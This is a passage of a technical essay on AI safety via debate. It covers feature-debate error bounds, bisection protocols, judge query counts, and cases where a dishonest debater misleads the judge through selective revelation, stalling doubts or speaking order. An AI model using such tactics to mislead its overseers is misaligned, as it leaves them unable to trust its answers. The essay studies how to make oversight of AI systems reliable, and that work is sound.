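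Proposition 13 in Kovařík and Carey's paper gives an error bound for Lipschitz questions. The idea is that either debater can reduce the diameter of the feasible set alone, by revealing the most important digits first. A debater who wants to do this reveals digits of the features in the following order:

1, then 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3, then 1, 2, 3, 4, …

The three arguments in the picture of (0.6, 0.25) are the first three in this sequence. We can calculate the diameter after *n* groups as follows:

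1. If the judge knows *k* digits of feature *i*, its range has width 1/2ᵏ. The feature's weight is 1/2ⁱ, so it contributes 1/2ⁱ⁺ᵏ to the diameter.
2. After *n* groups, the debater has revealed *n* digits of feature 1, *n* − 1 of feature 2, and so on down to one digit of feature *n*. The sum *i* + *k* is *n* + 1 for each of them, so together they contribute *n*/2ⁿ⁺¹.
3. The judge may know nothing about the later features. Their weights are 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, 1/2ⁿ⁺², and so on, which add up to 1/2ⁿ, or 2/2ⁿ⁺¹.
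4. The diameter is therefore at most (*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹. The debater has used 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 arguments.

The first argument reduces the diameter by 1/4, the next two by 1/8 each, the next three by 1/16 each, and so on. At each step, no other digit would reduce the diameter by more, so no other sequence would let a single debater shrink it faster.

The true world is always in the feasible set, so every world in the set is within (*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the true one. The answers in these worlds differ from the true answer by at most *C*(*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹, and so does the judge's belief, which is their average. The debater pushing the belief down can therefore keep it from ending more than this amount above the truth, and the debater pushing it up can keep it from ending more than this amount below. So both possible final beliefs, *L* and *H*, are within *C*(*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the truth, and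 by Lemma 8 so are all the optimal answers.

This argument limits the judge's error, but it doesn't imply that the debaters will make the set of possible worlds small. Optimal debaters may prefer other digits, as long as the judge's belief ends up at least as favourable to them as this sequence would guarantee.

### The published bound is slightly too strong

Kovařík and Carey state a simpler bound in Proposition 13, where the debate error is at most *C* divided by 2 to the power ⌊√*N*⌋, the square root of *N* rounded down. In their proof, they derive (*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ but replace it in the last step with 1/2ⁿ, which is an error because 1/2ⁿ is smaller for every *n* from 1 upwards. When *n* is 2, for example, the derived value is 1/2 and the replacement is 1/4.

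The simpler bound still holds for many values of *N*, because *n* is usually larger than ⌊√*N*⌋. The table compares the bounds for *C* = 1. Each debater makes *N* arguments, so the judge hears 2*N*.

| *N* | *n* | Bound from the derivation | Published bound | Bound if all worlds are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
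| 21 | 6 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| 55 | 10 | 0.0059 | 0.0078 | 0.0029 |

The published bound follows from the derivation when *N* is 3, 21, or at least 51, but not when *N* is 6 or 10.

A small example shows that the problem goes beyond a gap in the proof. Suppose each debater has one argument and the question is the cost of the building project, so *C* is 1 and the published bound is 0.5. In the true world, every feature is 0, and so is the cost. The judge gives this world a prior probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among three others. In each of those, a different one of the first three features is 0.49, the other two are 1, and all later features are 0.

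The debater arguing for a low cost does best by revealing that the first feature starts with 0. This leaves the true world and one other, in which the cost is 0.62. The opponent reveals a digit of the fourth feature, which is 0 in all four worlds, so this rules out none of them. The judge's final estimate is about 0.60, although the true answer is 0. This error exceeds the published bound but is smaller than the 0.75 from the derivation. With more worlds, the same construction also exceeds the published bound at *N* = 6 and *N* = 10.

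The example depends on an unusually bad prior. If the judge starts by considering all worlds equally likely, the bound from the derivation halves, because the average distance from any point in a range to the rest of the range is at most half its width. With this prior, the published bound holds for every *N*. The correction makes little difference to the general conclusion, since the error still falls rapidly as the debate gets longer. Kovařík and Carey say that their particular weights matter less than being able to translate the weights of arguments into limits on the error.

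### What the opponent can do about it

An opponent who doesn't want the judge to learn much can waste their own turns, for example by revealing digits of the thousandth feature, which has almost no effect on the diameter. The derivation already allows for this because it counts only one debater's arguments.

The opponent cannot make the feasible set larger, since no true argument can. They also cannot hinder the first debater by revealing a digit that the first debater was about to reveal. That digit helps the judge no matter who reveals it, and the first debater can then reveal the next digit of the same feature.

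Wasted turns still slow the debate down. With ten arguments each, one debater acting alone can reduce the diameter to 0.1875. If both debaters revealed the most useful digits, the same 20 arguments would reduce it to 0.07. If all worlds are equally likely, the volume falls to about one millionth either way, yet the judge could still be off by as much as 0.09 (the table's limit for this prior) on a question with *C* = 1.

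The judge can get a tighter error bound than the worst case by using what the debaters actually revealed. Adding up the features' contributions, as in step 1, gives the diameter of the final set, and the error in the judge's belief is at most *C* times that diameter. This bound holds even if the debaters played badly, provided all the digits are true.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Suppose a feature's value is 0.6. A debater falsely says that its first binary digit is 0, nobody objects, and the next three digits are reported truthfully as 0, 0 and 1. The judge concludes that the feature lies between 0.0625 and 0.125, which is too low by exactly one half. This range doesn't contain the truth, and further true digits of that feature only make it narrower.

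The error falls quickly because each feature matters at most half as much as the one before it. If a question depended equally on 100 features, a debater acting alone would need 100 arguments to halve the diameter. With the halving weights, 100 arguments reduce it to about 0.0006. Kovařík and Carey say that similar results hold for other ratios between the weights, but nobody can calculate the bound without first knowing a limit on each feature's influence. For a question about the likely effects of an immigration policy, it is hard to see how anyone would know these limits in advance.

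Proposition 13 assumes that the question is Lipschitz continuous. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, a yes/no question is Lipschitz continuous only if its answer is the same in every world, because otherwise the answer jumps somewhere. The proposition therefore applies more naturally to questions of degree, such as how much something will cost, than to questions with two possible answers.

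The vote on the grant is a partial exception, because the ballots can only be 0 or 1 and so a smooth formula can give the right verdict for every possible vote. But the third ballot, which has a weight of only 1/8, can change the answer from no to yes, so *C* must be at least 8. The bound then guarantees nothing until each debater has 15 arguments, although two each are enough to settle the question. When a few facts decide the answer, counting those facts gives a much better guarantee than measuring the diameter.

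Proposition 13 covers questions that Proposition 9 cannot. The cost of the building project depends on infinitely many features, so no finite number of arguments could reveal them all, but 21 arguments from each debater are enough to reduce the error to 0.0625. Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates resemble this one.

The judge also has to consider every digit, which means 42 arguments in that case. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead counts the parts of a debate that the judge must look at. That number can be much smaller when the debaters narrow their dispute to a single step of a computation.

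## How can a judge settle a long dispute by checking one step?

In information-limited debate, each argument narrows the range of some feature, so the judge learns more about what the world is like. Debaters can instead narrow the dispute. For example, if two people add up the same long column of figures and get different totals, they can compare their subtotals halfway down the page. If the subtotals differ, they disagree about something in the top half, and if they match, about something in the bottom half. A few more comparisons lead them to a single line, where a third person can see who made the mistake without checking the rest of the page. This method is called bisection.

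### A million steps in twenty rounds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use bisection as a warm-up for their main results. The debate is about what a computer program will output. Everyone knows the program and its input, but the judge doesn't have time to run it. One debater, the claimant, says that the program outputs "yes", and the other, the challenger, disputes this. The *state* of the program at any moment is everything it needs to carry on from there, such as the contents of its memory and its place in the instructions. The debate goes like this:

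1. The claimant gives the program's state halfway through the disputed stretch, which at the start is the whole run.
2. The challenger says which half contains an error.
3. That half becomes the disputed stretch, and the debaters repeat the process until one step of the program remains.
4. The judge carries out that step. If the result matches what the claimant said, the claimant wins. Otherwise the challenger wins.

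The judge also checks that each state the claimant gave is one the program could be in at all. (The formal listing in the paper accidentally sends the debate into the half that the challenger accepts. The proof makes the intended rule clear.)

Suppose the program runs for a million steps, and the claimant's account is correct until it goes wrong at step 700,000.

| Round | The claimant gives the state after step | Is it right? | Steps still in dispute | How many |
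|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | 500,001 to 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | 500,001 to 750,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | 625,001 to 750,000 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Yes | 687,501 to 750,000 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 718,750 | No | 687,501 to 718,750 | 31,250 |

After ten rounds, fewer than a thousand steps remain. After twenty, only step 700,000 is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

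A dishonest claimant gains nothing by making up each state in response to the challenger's last choice instead of sticking to one false account. The disputed stretch always begins with a correct state and ends with one that the program wouldn't reach from there, so there must be an error in the second half if the claimant gives the correct middle state, and in the first half if they give a wrong one. The challenger can tell which by running the program through the first half, which takes fewer than a million steps over the whole debate. An honest claimant is also safe, because every state they give is correct and the last step will check out whichever halves the challenger picks.

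The judge reads 20 states and runs one step. The judge then knows who lost but has not checked the other 999,999 steps, so the feasible set may still be enormous.

### Earlier uses of bisection

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the halving trick comes from classical proofs in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, applied a related idea to cloud computing, where a customer gives the same job to several servers that might cheat. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a protocol that always gives the customer the right answer if at least one server is honest. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the job's length. The servers use hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, to commit to a long state without sending all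 of it. The researchers also built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on real cloud servers.

*Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) uses a similar game to find the first point where two servers' records of a blockchain differ. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), the customer asks two servers the same questions until they disagree. The customer then looks up the answer to that question and from then on believes only the server that got it right.

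These methods assume that one of the servers is honest. In debate, both AI systems may be trying only to win, so the rules must make telling the truth the way to win.

### Steps that only a person can judge

Checking one step of a program is easy, but an argument about a contract may depend on whether a clause is ambiguous, which only a person can settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions. The debaters have learned to predict its answers, but the judge has to ask real people, which is expensive. The aim is to settle a debate about a very long argument with only a few of these questions.

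In the full protocol, the claimant writes out the entire argument and the challenger names one faulty step. The judge reads only that step and the earlier parts it directly depends on, instead of 20 complete states. A debater or the judge may also *cross-examine* a debater by questioning separate copies of it that cannot communicate with each other, which makes a lie harder to keep consistent.

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest debater wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, and the honest debater does only slightly more work than solving the problem alone would take. The name "doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the judge's and the honest debater's work. Earlier theory allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, so a debate could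 meet its standard even if the honest debater could win only by trying every possible solution.

Another version of debate handles judgements on which people disagree. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its method. For each study, the claimant estimates the share of people who would find such a flaw, say three quarters. The debaters then draw a random number together, so that neither can rig it, and use it to decide whether the argument continues as if the study were flawed. If the challenger thinks an estimate is wrong, they can stop the debate there. The judge then asks a sample of people, and the claimant wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to the estimate.

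Here the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can raise that rate by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors in the individual judgements. If no judgement's probability is off by more than 0.001, the final probability of a "yes" is off by less than 0.001 × *K*. *K* is small for an average over many people's answers, but very large for whether an odd number of people said yes, because one changed answer reverses that result. The method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for a million-step argument.

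The number of judgements can be fixed and still be large. With *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples for a single disputed estimate, because the judge has to detect an error as small as 1/600. These constants were chosen for a proof, and a practical version could probably use far fewer samples, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that.

It also assumes that the debaters can write out an argument that a person could check in full if they had enough time. An honest challenger can find a false step because they can redo all the work. If they couldn't, knowing the conclusion was false wouldn't be enough to win.

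### Dogs, cats and commitments

People use something like bisection in ordinary arguments. Kovařík and Carey give an example with high-level claims, which feature debate lacks. The debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can look at only one pixel. One debater says the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The other replies that it is a collar on a white cat. They continue until one of them contradicts their own answer or an earlier statement, or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to check. For instance, the cat's defender might say a certain pixel is white, which it couldn't be if it belonged to a brown ear. The dog's defender says the pixel is brown, and the judge looks at it.

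On its own, one brown pixel is weak evidence about whether the animal is a dog. Checking it settles this debate because both debaters had already made their larger claims depend on its color. If the pixel were white and the dog's defender could then say that the ear was somewhere else, checking it would have achieved nothing.

Bisection also depends on such *commitments*. If the claimant could change the middle state after the challenger picked a half, a liar would win every time. For example, if the challenger picked the second half, the claimant could replace the middle state with one that leads to the false result. The second half would then be correct, and the error would be in the first half, which is no longer in dispute.

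Kovařík and Carey suggest that, to include such claims, a model would need rules for how each new argument changes what the debaters have committed to, and a way to represent how claims depend on one another. In a computation, each state follows from the previous one by a fixed rule, but ordinary claims often aren't connected that way. The debaters may agree about every detail of the brown patch and still disagree about whether dogs' ears look like that.

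### What feature debate loses without these claims

A critic of Kovařík and Carey's model argued that leaving these claims out greatly reduces the range of questions debate can answer. The argument uses two standard classes of problems:

- *P* contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square.
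- *PSPACE* contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes.

Every problem in P is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that PSPACE contains much harder problems as well, although nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that optimal debaters could in principle enable a judge who can only solve problems in P to settle any question in PSPACE. This is possible because the judge hears only one path through the tree of possible arguments and replies, while optimal debaters consider every path when deciding what to say. If each speaker has two options at every turn, a debate of 20 turns has about a million possible paths.

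In feature debate, the judge must work out the answer from the revealed facts alone. The critic concluded that a judge with limited time can then answer only questions in P. This is a rough argument rather than a theorem, since the debaters still help the judge by finding the relevant facts. But the difference it identifies is real, as the committee of 101 members shows. In feature debate, each side needed 51 arguments to be sure of settling a majority vote. If the debaters can make claims about subtotals, the claimant might say that there were 51 yes votes, 26 among the first 51 ballots and 25 among the last 50. The challenger picks the half with the false count, the claimant splits that half again, and after at most seven rounds the judge looks at a single ballot.

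The critic used the same approach on several questions that Kovařík and Carey had constructed to make feature debate fail. One of the model's authors agreed that those failures disappear once debaters can challenge each other's claims, but said the examples were meant to illustrate general problems. He expected other kinds of debate to have difficult questions of their own. He thought there would always be a limit to how far a debater could lead a judge from what the judge already understood, and that a true answer beyond that limit would lose.

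I think both are right, because they are talking about different things.

The reply to the criticism of one model's limits is about debate in general. Bisection helps only when an error in the whole must show up in a part the judge can check.

### How much does the judge have to read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's workload by how many bits (0s and 1s) the judge reads. Each bit read counts as one query, whether it comes from the debate or the original input. Anything the debaters write that the judge doesn't read doesn't count, so the debate can be very long.

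Suppose a circuit can answer the question. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The claimant writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge needs log₂ *s* queries to read which gate the challenger named. Three more reveal the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, so the total is at most

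log₂ *s* + 3.

Another method applies to circuits in which no path from input to output passes through many gates. The debaters take turns tracing a path from the output back to one bit of the input, and the judge then checks that bit. The method takes at most one query more than the number of gates on the longest path.

The judge also needs at least log₂ *n* queries if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. Each query has two possible results, so a judge who makes *q* queries can look at fewer than 2^*q* different places across all possible debates. If 2^*q* is less than *n*, the judge never looks at some bit of the input, and so cannot notice when changing that bit changes the right answer.

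For harder questions, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. The claimant then writes out the calculation by which a judge would decide it, and the challenger looks for an error in that calculation. In this way, a number of queries proportional to log *n* is enough for every problem in PSPACE. (The exact theorem concerns PSPACE/poly, which also allows the judge a fixed hint for each input length.)

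The paper concludes that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the lower limit, and the number that the proof guarantees to be enough depends on the size of the circuit:

| Gates in the circuit, for a million-bit input | Queries that are always enough |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 23 |
| 1 trillion | 43 |
| 1 quintillion (10¹⁸) | 63 |

Even 63 queries is very few, and the judge uses 60 of them only to find out where to look. A small number of queries may still take a human judge a long time, because one step of a legal or scientific argument could take an afternoon to check. The results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is not yet known whether debates between real AI models can work with so few queries.

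Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a judge who chooses at random what to read can settle any PSPACE question with high probability by reading a fixed number of bits of the debate, however long the input is. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that even a randomising judge needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 queries if the answer depends on the whole input. The results are compatible because Condon and colleagues don't count the judge's reading of the input, while the newer paper does. Counting it is more useful when the input is itself too long for a person to read, such as a huge contract.

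### Can a judge learn from claims that nobody checked?

Suppose a judge who can add only two numbers at a time wants the sum of 4, 9, 7, 12, 5, 11, 8 and 6. The correct total is 62, but the claimant says 63, with 32 from the first four numbers and 31 from the last four. The challenger disputes the 31. The claimant splits it into 5 + 11 = 16 and 8 + 6 = 15, and the challenger disputes the 15. The judge adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and the challenger wins.

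One objection to debate is that the judge learns very little from this check. The judge has checked one pair of numbers and knows that the claimant's account contains an error, but hasn't checked the 32 or the 16. An error in one of those could cancel out the error in the 15, so what the judge has verified doesn't rule out a total of 63.

How much the judge trusts the debaters also affects what they learn to do. If the judge distrusts them and rewards whichever total seems more probable, the exchange will barely change the judge's mind, so a debater who breaks a total into parts gains little and gives the opponent more to attack. If the judge instead assumes that the first speaker is usually right, that speaker can refuse to explain the total and still win.

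Bisection avoids these problems by changing what the judge rewards. The claimant must give the middle state, and the result of the last step decides the debate, whatever the judge thinks of the original claim. Under this rule, a claimant with the right total can always win, and a competent challenger can always defeat a claimant with the wrong total. This is stronger than the usual equilibrium argument because the honest strategy works against every opponent, including one who plays badly. Researchers at OpenAI used a similar rule in experiments in 2019. When the debaters disagreed about a smaller claim, the judge decided the debate on that claim alone.

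The objection therefore works against judges who reward the answer they find most probable, but not against judges who follow the rule. It still affects what the judge should believe afterwards, because an incompetent challenger may fail to expose a false claim. In a million-step dispute with one faulty step, a challenger who picks the wrong half even once loses, because all the remaining steps are correct.

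The table shows how much this matters, assuming that the claimant is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, that a false account contains exactly one faulty step, and that a claimant who is right makes no mistakes.

| Chance that the challenger picks the right half in each round | Chance of exposing a false claim in 20 rounds | Probability that a winning claimant is right |
|---|---|---|
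| 50% | About one in a million | 50% |
| 90% | 12% | 53% |
| 99% | 82% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% |

A challenger at the start of training might do no better than chance, so false claims would almost always win and the challenger would rarely get a reward to learn from. Training might not find a winning honest strategy, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

The judge also cannot tell from the transcript which row of the table applies. Developers could estimate the challenger's skill by planting errors in accounts they know are correct, although a planted error may be easier to find than one a debater has hidden.

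## Which questions leave the judge uncertain or confidently wrong?

Debaters who can only reveal facts need enough turns to reveal the ones that matter. Kovařík and Carey show that debate is guaranteed to give a true answer when each debater has as many arguments as there are relevant features (Proposition 9). If each debater has only *N* arguments and the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the debate error can be 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and for some questions it averages 1/2 over all worlds (Proposition 10).

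The vote on the grant showed that not every question is this bad. To prove the proposition, Kovařík and Carey construct one question that produces the maximal error and another that produces the average error of 1/2. They then describe how a debater can make almost any question harder.

### When one side has more to prove

Suppose a building may open only if it passed all ten of its safety inspections. Each inspection is a feature, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the judge considers the two results equally likely for each inspection. In fact the building passed all ten. Each debater has five arguments.

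The "yes" debater reveals five passes. The "no" debater has nothing helpful to show, so it spends each turn on something irrelevant. Five inspections remain unknown, so the judge gives a probability of (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, about 3%, that the building passed them all. The order of speaking makes no difference, so 1/32 is the only optimal answer, and it is off by 0.97.

| Arguments each | Belief that the building passed all ten | Debate error |
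|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.97 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 0.875 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

Kovařík and Carey call such questions *unfair*. If the building had failed an inspection, the "no" debater could prove it with one argument, while the "yes" debater needs ten. Anyone who argues that a program has no bugs or that a proof has no gaps has the same problem.

With nine arguments each, the error in the table is only 0.5. To get the maximal error, the proof uses features that are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the question is whether *N* + 1 of them are exactly 1. The judge assigns zero probability to a feature being exactly 1, so one hidden feature is enough to keep the judge's belief at 0 when the true answer is 1.

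This may look like a trick that depends on infinite precision, but a smooth question behaves almost as badly. Suppose the answer is the product of all *N* + 1 features, each raised to the 99th power. If every feature is 1, the answer is 1. The judge expects a hidden feature's 99th power to be 1/100 on average, so one hidden feature leaves the belief at 0.01. (Kovařík and Carey also say that yes/no features with even odds would give the maximal error, but the table shows that the error is then 1/2. If the judge thought each pass had only a 1% chance, the error would be 0.99.)

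The failure is rare if the judge's prior is right, because only one building in 1,024 would pass all ten inspections. For any other building, the "no" debater reveals a failed inspection and the judge correctly ends at 0. The average error is therefore below 0.001, and a developer who tested debate on buildings drawn from this prior would think it nearly perfect.

Kovařík and Carey warn that such failures could become normal with a biased judge. Suppose each inspection has a 99% chance of ending in a pass, but the judge thinks the chance is 50%. About 90% of buildings then pass all ten inspections, but after seeing five passes, the judge puts the chance that any one of them did so at 3%. A judge with the right prior would put it at 95%.

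### When every fact can reverse the answer

The other half of Proposition 10 uses the question of whether the number of 1s is odd. A lamp with ten switches can illustrate this. Flipping any switch changes the lamp from off to on or from on to off, as with the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase. If the lamp starts off and somebody flips some of the switches once each, the lamp ends up on if the number of flipped switches is odd.

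If the judge thinks each switch had an even chance of being flipped, learning whether nine of the ten were flipped leaves the judge's belief about the lamp at 1/2, because the tenth is equally likely to preserve or reverse the answer. Yet learning about those nine reduces the number of possible worlds from 1,024 to two.

The debater who would lose if all ten switches were revealed can always keep one hidden, unless the opponent has enough arguments to reveal all ten alone. If each debater has nine arguments or fewer, the only optimal answer is therefore 1/2. The truth is always 0 or 1, so the error is 1/2 in every world.

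A critic of the model saw little wrong with this result, because the judge began and ended at 1/2, so the debate neither helped nor misled anyone. A researcher who helped develop the model replied that whether the result is a problem depends on how people use the outcome. They may start with a guess they would never act on, run a debate, and then act on whichever answer wins. If the debaters have to say "on" or "off", a coin toss decides that answer.

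The debate becomes much more misleading when the judge thinks flips are rare. Suppose the judge gives each switch a 1% chance of having been flipped. Each hidden switch multiplies the difference between the chances of an even and an odd number of flips by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. With *m* switches hidden, the chance that an odd number of them were flipped is therefore

(1 − 0.98ᵐ)/2.

For five hidden switches, this is 4.8%. The judge is thus 95% confident that the hidden switches don't change the answer. Now suppose that somebody flipped all ten, so the lamp is off. The judge's belief that the lamp is on changes as follows:

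| Flips revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in "on" | 9% | 92% | 7% | 93% | 6% | 95% | 4% | 97% | 2% | 99% | 0% |

Each flip reverses the judge's opinion and makes the judge more confident. Just before the last flip, the judge is 99% sure of the wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey call these debates *unstable* and compare them to debates where the judge always sides with whoever spoke last.

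If each debater has five arguments, the last speaker wins. The judge ends up assigning "on" a probability of 95% when the debater arguing for "on" speaks last, and 6% when the one arguing for "off" does.

The critic objected that a judge in a very surprising world ought to be surprised. This is fair for the example, because each debater can reveal up to five flips alone, so the correct side can lose only if there were at least six. The judge's prior gives that a chance of about one in five billion. But the author replied that a judge with a wrong prior can have the same trouble in ordinary worlds. If each switch really had an even chance of being flipped, there would be six or more flips 38% of the time, and in all those cases the debate error could exceed 0.9.

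### Cheap doubts

A debater arguing for the wrong answer can still use up the other side's turns. Suppose the judge is sure that a contract is valid unless something was wrong with the signature. The "no" debater reveals that the company had dismissed the signer earlier on the day she signed. The contract looks invalid until the "yes" debater reveals that the board let her keep her signing authority until midnight. The judge again thinks the contract is valid, but the "yes" debater has used a turn to answer the objection.

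Kovařík and Carey show how to add such a distraction to any question. They use a *stalling function*, in which *x* = 1 means that there is a problem and *y* = 1 means that there is a fix:

*S*(*x*, *y*) = 0 if *x* = 1 and *y* ≠ 1; otherwise *S*(*x*, *y*) = 1.

The answer to the new question is the old answer multiplied by *S*, which is 0 if there is a problem without a fix and 1 otherwise. The interesting worlds have both the problem and the fix, so the judge's doubt is groundless, but the judge doesn't know that yet.

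If the judge treats the problem and the fix as independent and gives each a probability of 0.01, the possibility of a problem only lowers its belief that the contract is valid from 1 to 0.99. Revealing the problem then lowers that belief to 0.01, and revealing the fix raises it to 1. The drop is so large because the judge expected neither the problem nor the fix.

A question can contain many of these traps, and answering one doubt may take several facts. Suppose the honest side needs three arguments to prove its original case, and the opponent can raise four doubts that each take three facts to answer. The honest side now needs 3 + 4 × 3 = 15 arguments, while the opponent needs only four to raise all the doubts. Answering the doubts before the opponent raises them would take the honest side just as many turns.

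Proposition 9 still holds for such questions, because every problem and every fix counts as a relevant feature, but it guarantees nothing until the debate is very long.

### What the debaters could do with larger claims

These examples are hard partly because the debaters can only reveal facts. If the judge could require the "no" debater to name a failed inspection, the judge could settle the question by checking that one, and the "yes" debater would no longer have to show all ten.

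Bisection works for the lamp. One debater states whether the number of flips was odd or even in each half of the disputed switches. This kind of question is usually called *parity*. A circuit can compute the parity of a million bits with fewer than a million gates, so by the formula in *Debate is efficient with your time*, 23 queries are always enough. In feature debate, each side would need a million arguments.

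Proposition 10 is therefore a limit on debates that reveal one fact at a time. It applies to other debates only to the extent that their arguments work the same way, for example when the debaters can't agree on how to divide a question into parts.

### Swapping the order of speaking

Kovařík and Carey's rule about speaking order can serve as a test even when no one knows the true answer. Researchers can run the debate twice, switching the order of the debaters the second time, and see whether the result changes.

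In the lamp debate with rare flips, the optimal answers range from 0.06 to 0.95. By Corollary 11 in the paper, when debaters answer 0.2 and 0.8, whoever speaks last gains a margin of 0.6. The two final beliefs are also 0.9 apart, so the largest possible error is at least 0.45, whether the lamp is on or off.

The table shows the test's results for this section's examples when the debaters are optimal. Each debater has five arguments about the inspections and the lamp, and one about the contract.

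| Question | True answer | Final belief if "yes" speaks first | Final belief if "no" speaks first | Largest debate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on? Judge thinks flips are rare | No (0) | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Contract valid? Two possible doubts, one fact answers each | Yes (1) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Building passed all ten inspections? | Yes (1) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Lamp on? Judge thinks flips have even odds | No (0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
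| Contract valid? One possible doubt, two facts needed to answer it | Yes (1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

(In the last row, the judge gives each of the two facts a 10% chance, so the complete answer to the doubt is still a 1% event.)

The test detects the first two failures, where either side can win the judge over by speaking last, but misses the other three. In those, the side with the truth has too few arguments to prove its case even when it speaks last, so both orders lead to the same wrong answer. A large gap between the two orders is a reason to distrust the debate, but the error can be close to 1 even when there is no gap.

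A gap is also harder to interpret with real judges, because it may come from their habits. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories and picked the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Feature debate predicts the opposite, an advantage for the last speaker.

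However, Liu and colleagues never ran the same debate with the speaking order reversed. They used four stories, and the accuser of the real culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The stories also differed in difficulty, with accuracy among the judges who explained their verdicts ranging from 29% on one story to 72% on another. Differences between the stories may therefore explain some or all of the apparent effect of order. A proper test has to use the same question in both orders.

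The debate's format determines how to test whether the order of arguments affects the judge's verdict. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* compares turn-based debates with simultaneous ones, in which both sides write each round without seeing the other's latest argument. In the simultaneous format, the experimenters could show the judge the same arguments in the opposite order. A change in the verdict would then have to come from the judge, since neither debater had more to reply to than the other. In the turn-based format, the second debater's arguments respond to the first's, so swapping them would make no sense. The debaters have to argue again in the opposite order, and the result mixes the advantage of replying with any preference the judge has for the first or last argument they read.

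### What the judge's confidence leaves out

The judge's final belief reflects how much the hidden facts could still matter under the prior, so it is a good warning when a debate ends too early and the judge knows that it did. When the judge assigns probability 1/2 to the lamp being on, the judge has learned nothing about whether it is on. Kovařík and Carey suggest that a judge could be allowed to ignore uninformative debates, which would be sensible here.

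High confidence is much harder to interpret. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, even the judges who reported the most confidence were right less than half the time. The judge in feature debate never miscalculates, but it ignores that debaters choose what to reveal, so it can be 95% sure that the lamp is on when it is off.

The lamp debate leaves other evidence that something is wrong. The judge's opinion has reversed five times by then. Under the judge's prior, the chance that ten switches include at least five flipped ones is about one in 40 million, which is a strong reason to doubt the prior. The final figure of 95% doesn't include this doubt, so developers would have to look at how the belief changed during the debate to notice the problem.

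The inspections produce no such warning. A judge who expects half of them to end in a pass won't find five passes surprising. The belief rises steadily from 0.1% to 3%, and swapping the order of the inspections changes nothing. The judge's uncertainty, measured as entropy, increases from 0.01 to 0.2 bits as the belief moves in the right direction. The judge already feels sure before the first argument, so someone who stopped the debate at that level of confidence would never hear any of the arguments.

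Taken at face value, a belief of 3% means that about three in every hundred such buildings passed all their inspections. But with optimal debaters, every building that leaves the judge at 3% passed them all, because the "no" debater would have revealed any failure and the judge would have ended at 0. The judge misses this by drawing no conclusion from what a debater leaves out.

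## How should a judge weigh evidence that debaters selected?

When each fact bears on the answer separately, the judge can weigh the facts by adding them up. This makes it easiest to measure how much worse the judge does by ignoring how debaters select their facts.

### Adding up independent evidence

Suppose the question is whether a painting is genuine. No single fact proves it either way, but many facts make one answer more likely. Kovařík and Carey model such questions as debates with independent evidence. Let *X* be 1 if the painting is genuine and 0 if it is a forgery. The debaters can't reveal *X* itself, only features related to it, such as the pigment or the signature.

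In the model, the features are independent given *X*. Among genuine paintings, knowing the pigment doesn't help predict the signature, and the same is true among forgeries. This assumption fails when two facts have a common cause. A forger who paints over an old picture gets an old canvas and old nails together, so a judge who has already counted the canvas as evidence should give the nails little extra weight.

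For a single fact, Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

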